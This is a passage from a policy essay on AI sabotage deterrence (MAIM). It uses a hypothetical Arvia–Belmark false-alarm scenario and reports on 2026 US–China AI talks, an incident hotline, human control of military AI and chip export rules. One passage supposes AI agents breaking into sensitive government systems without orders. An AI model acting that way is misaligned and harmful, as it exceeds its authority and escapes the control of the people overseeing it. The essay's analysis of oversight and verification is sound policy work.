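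Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined state, because a state that halts its project to avoid sabotage gives up roughly what it would lose to sabotage, namely the project. If they are right, governments will expect more secret projects and act on weaker signals, and a state that sets off a false alarm will be more likely to be attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a determined state, because defending against sabotage would use up resources the state could otherwise spend on research, and threats aimed at especially risky methods, such as a recursion, could push it towards safer ones.

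### Notice, inspection and reversible responses

The simplest way to interrupt the chain is for Arvia to tell Belmark what it suspects and give it time to answer before acting. Warning Belmark is dangerous if the charge is true, because Belmark could copy its model to another site, remove records or identify Arvia's spy. It is least dangerous when the evidence is a large training cluster, which nobody can move in a few days.

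The length of the notice matters as much as giving it. A project with a 60% chance of succeeding within a month, and the same chance each day until it does, has only about a 9% chance of succeeding within three days. If a check took three days instead of a month, Arvia would have to be about 56% sure the project was real, rather than 16%, for immediate sabotage to be the better choice. But American negotiators needed months to get access to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. Three days would be enough only if both sides had already agreed who could visit, what they could see and how they would report.

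Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI verifier could do part of the inspecting. It would examine code and commands on site and might report only whether the facility was creating a forbidden model, so Belmark would not have to reveal its designs to human inspectors. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the verifier, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it. Like human inspectors, it could clear only the sites it examined.

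An accuser could make inspections more attractive by promising not to attack any site that passed one. Hendrycks and colleagues present the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections, but the threat provides leverage only while passing an inspection protects a site from attack. A state that sabotages a site before asking to inspect it loses that leverage.

A government that feels it must act before verifying an allegation can choose a reversible measure. Suspending chip deliveries or access to rented computing would slow a suspected project, and the accuser could lift the suspension and pay compensation if the allegation proved false. The levels of the MAIM ladder vary a good deal in how reversible they are. A spoiled training run costs time and money, and a developer with good backups can restore deleted code. Returning a stolen model would achieve little, because the thief may keep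 a copy, and a strike on a data centre may kill people.

But an accuser loses less by using reversible measures, so it may use them on weaker evidence and more often. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would reduce this problem by letting states stop AI projects together. If both sides' large training runs paused after an alarm, Arvia's mistaken alarms would also interrupt its own training, which would give it a reason to avoid frivolous ones. The pause would resemble the fixed suspension in Green and Porter's model, which needs a trigger that everyone can observe. It would not stop work at an undeclared site, and each side would have to be sure that the other could not use the switch as a weapon.

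### The incident channel

The United States and China took a first step towards direct communication in September 2026. After a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel between the two governments for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave a matching Chinese account, with the next round due in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notifications each side would give.

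According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described his aim as prompt warnings from either side about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

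A warning system of this kind is best suited to accidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher LaRoche, who thought a hotline could help if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems without orders, because it is unclear how either government would otherwise assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. In that case, the government responsible knows that the intrusion was not ordered, which the victim does not, and has a reason to say so. The hotline might therefore keep a dispute over an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face from becoming one between states.

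If an AGI project is falsely alleged, Belmark has no incident to report, because nothing has happened. Arvia would have to raise its suspicion first, and an agreement about alerts may not require it to. If it did, Belmark's denial would reach Arvia faster but would be no easier to believe. To help, the channel would have to cover suspected violations as well as accidents, and quickly connect the caller to someone who could arrange a visit or postpone an attack.

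Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The clearest result on AI came from Bessent, who said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state agency's account is consistent with this but less specific. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to that account as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By 28 November neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump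 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

This understanding would affect the later steps of a spiral more than the early ones. It could prevent an automated system from launching a counter-attack because of a false reading, but it would not prevent human analysts from misjudging a data centre or leaders from ordering sabotage. Humans made all the decisions in the story of Arvia and Belmark.

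Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what these would be, when negotiators would settle them or how they would apply. Asked on NBC what he meant by guardrails on a minimal basis, Trump said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters. In the public remarks these outlets reported, neither Trump nor Bessent defined an incident or named a contact for the channel.

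The two governments left the details to their officials. On 21 November, the Taiwanese paper United Daily News reported that they had confirmed 27 November for the next session of the dialogue. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led an earlier session in September, during their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts that session as the first AI dialogue and as part of the trade consultations.

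This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders who already know each other, but it has two drawbacks for handling a false accusation. First, evidence of a secret AGI project would come from intelligence agencies, and any order to sabotage it would probably go to them or to the military, which has separate crisis contacts. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Unless someone connects these contacts with the AI channel, an official who learned of a planned attack might not know that the other side had just offered an explanation. Second, the same trade officials also have to argue about chips, and a quarrel there could interrupt their talks on AI.

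### New chip controls and threatened countermeasures

Such a quarrel began three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and several other countries. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* adds that the rule requires new licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Existing data centres have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain approval.

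The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that China's commerce ministry said the rule contradicted understandings between the two leaders, asked for consultation, and said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* suggested that China might again restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, since the truce covering them expires on 10 January 2027.

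So far, this dispute has not become a spiral. The United States published its rule, and China objected in public and made its reply conditional, so it is clear who did what. The leaders met as planned, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting despite the friction. Bessent said afterwards that the limits on chips would stay, and the leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. An open trade restriction like this is a much safer way to slow a rival than covert sabotage, even if the suspicion behind it is wrong, because the other side can protest, bargain and wait.

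The new rule may still make future accusations harder to judge. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips' foreign owner knows the customer and keeps records of the computing it uses. If the company loses that access and moves its work to chips at home, American officials will know less about it. Officials could learn more about companies that receive licences, because their applications would show what they wanted to rent. The net effect depends on how many licences Washington grants.

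The rule also gives China innocent reasons to act in ways that might look suspicious. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can still buy with a licence, while they tried to build their own supply. An analyst who expected a secret project could take the low orders as a sign that China already had enough chips from hidden sources. That reading would be more tempting because American officials were also examining suspected smuggling through Singapore. Yet the controls would lead to a larger domestic chip industry, new data centres inside China and fewer foreign orders even if nobody in China were building AGI in secret.
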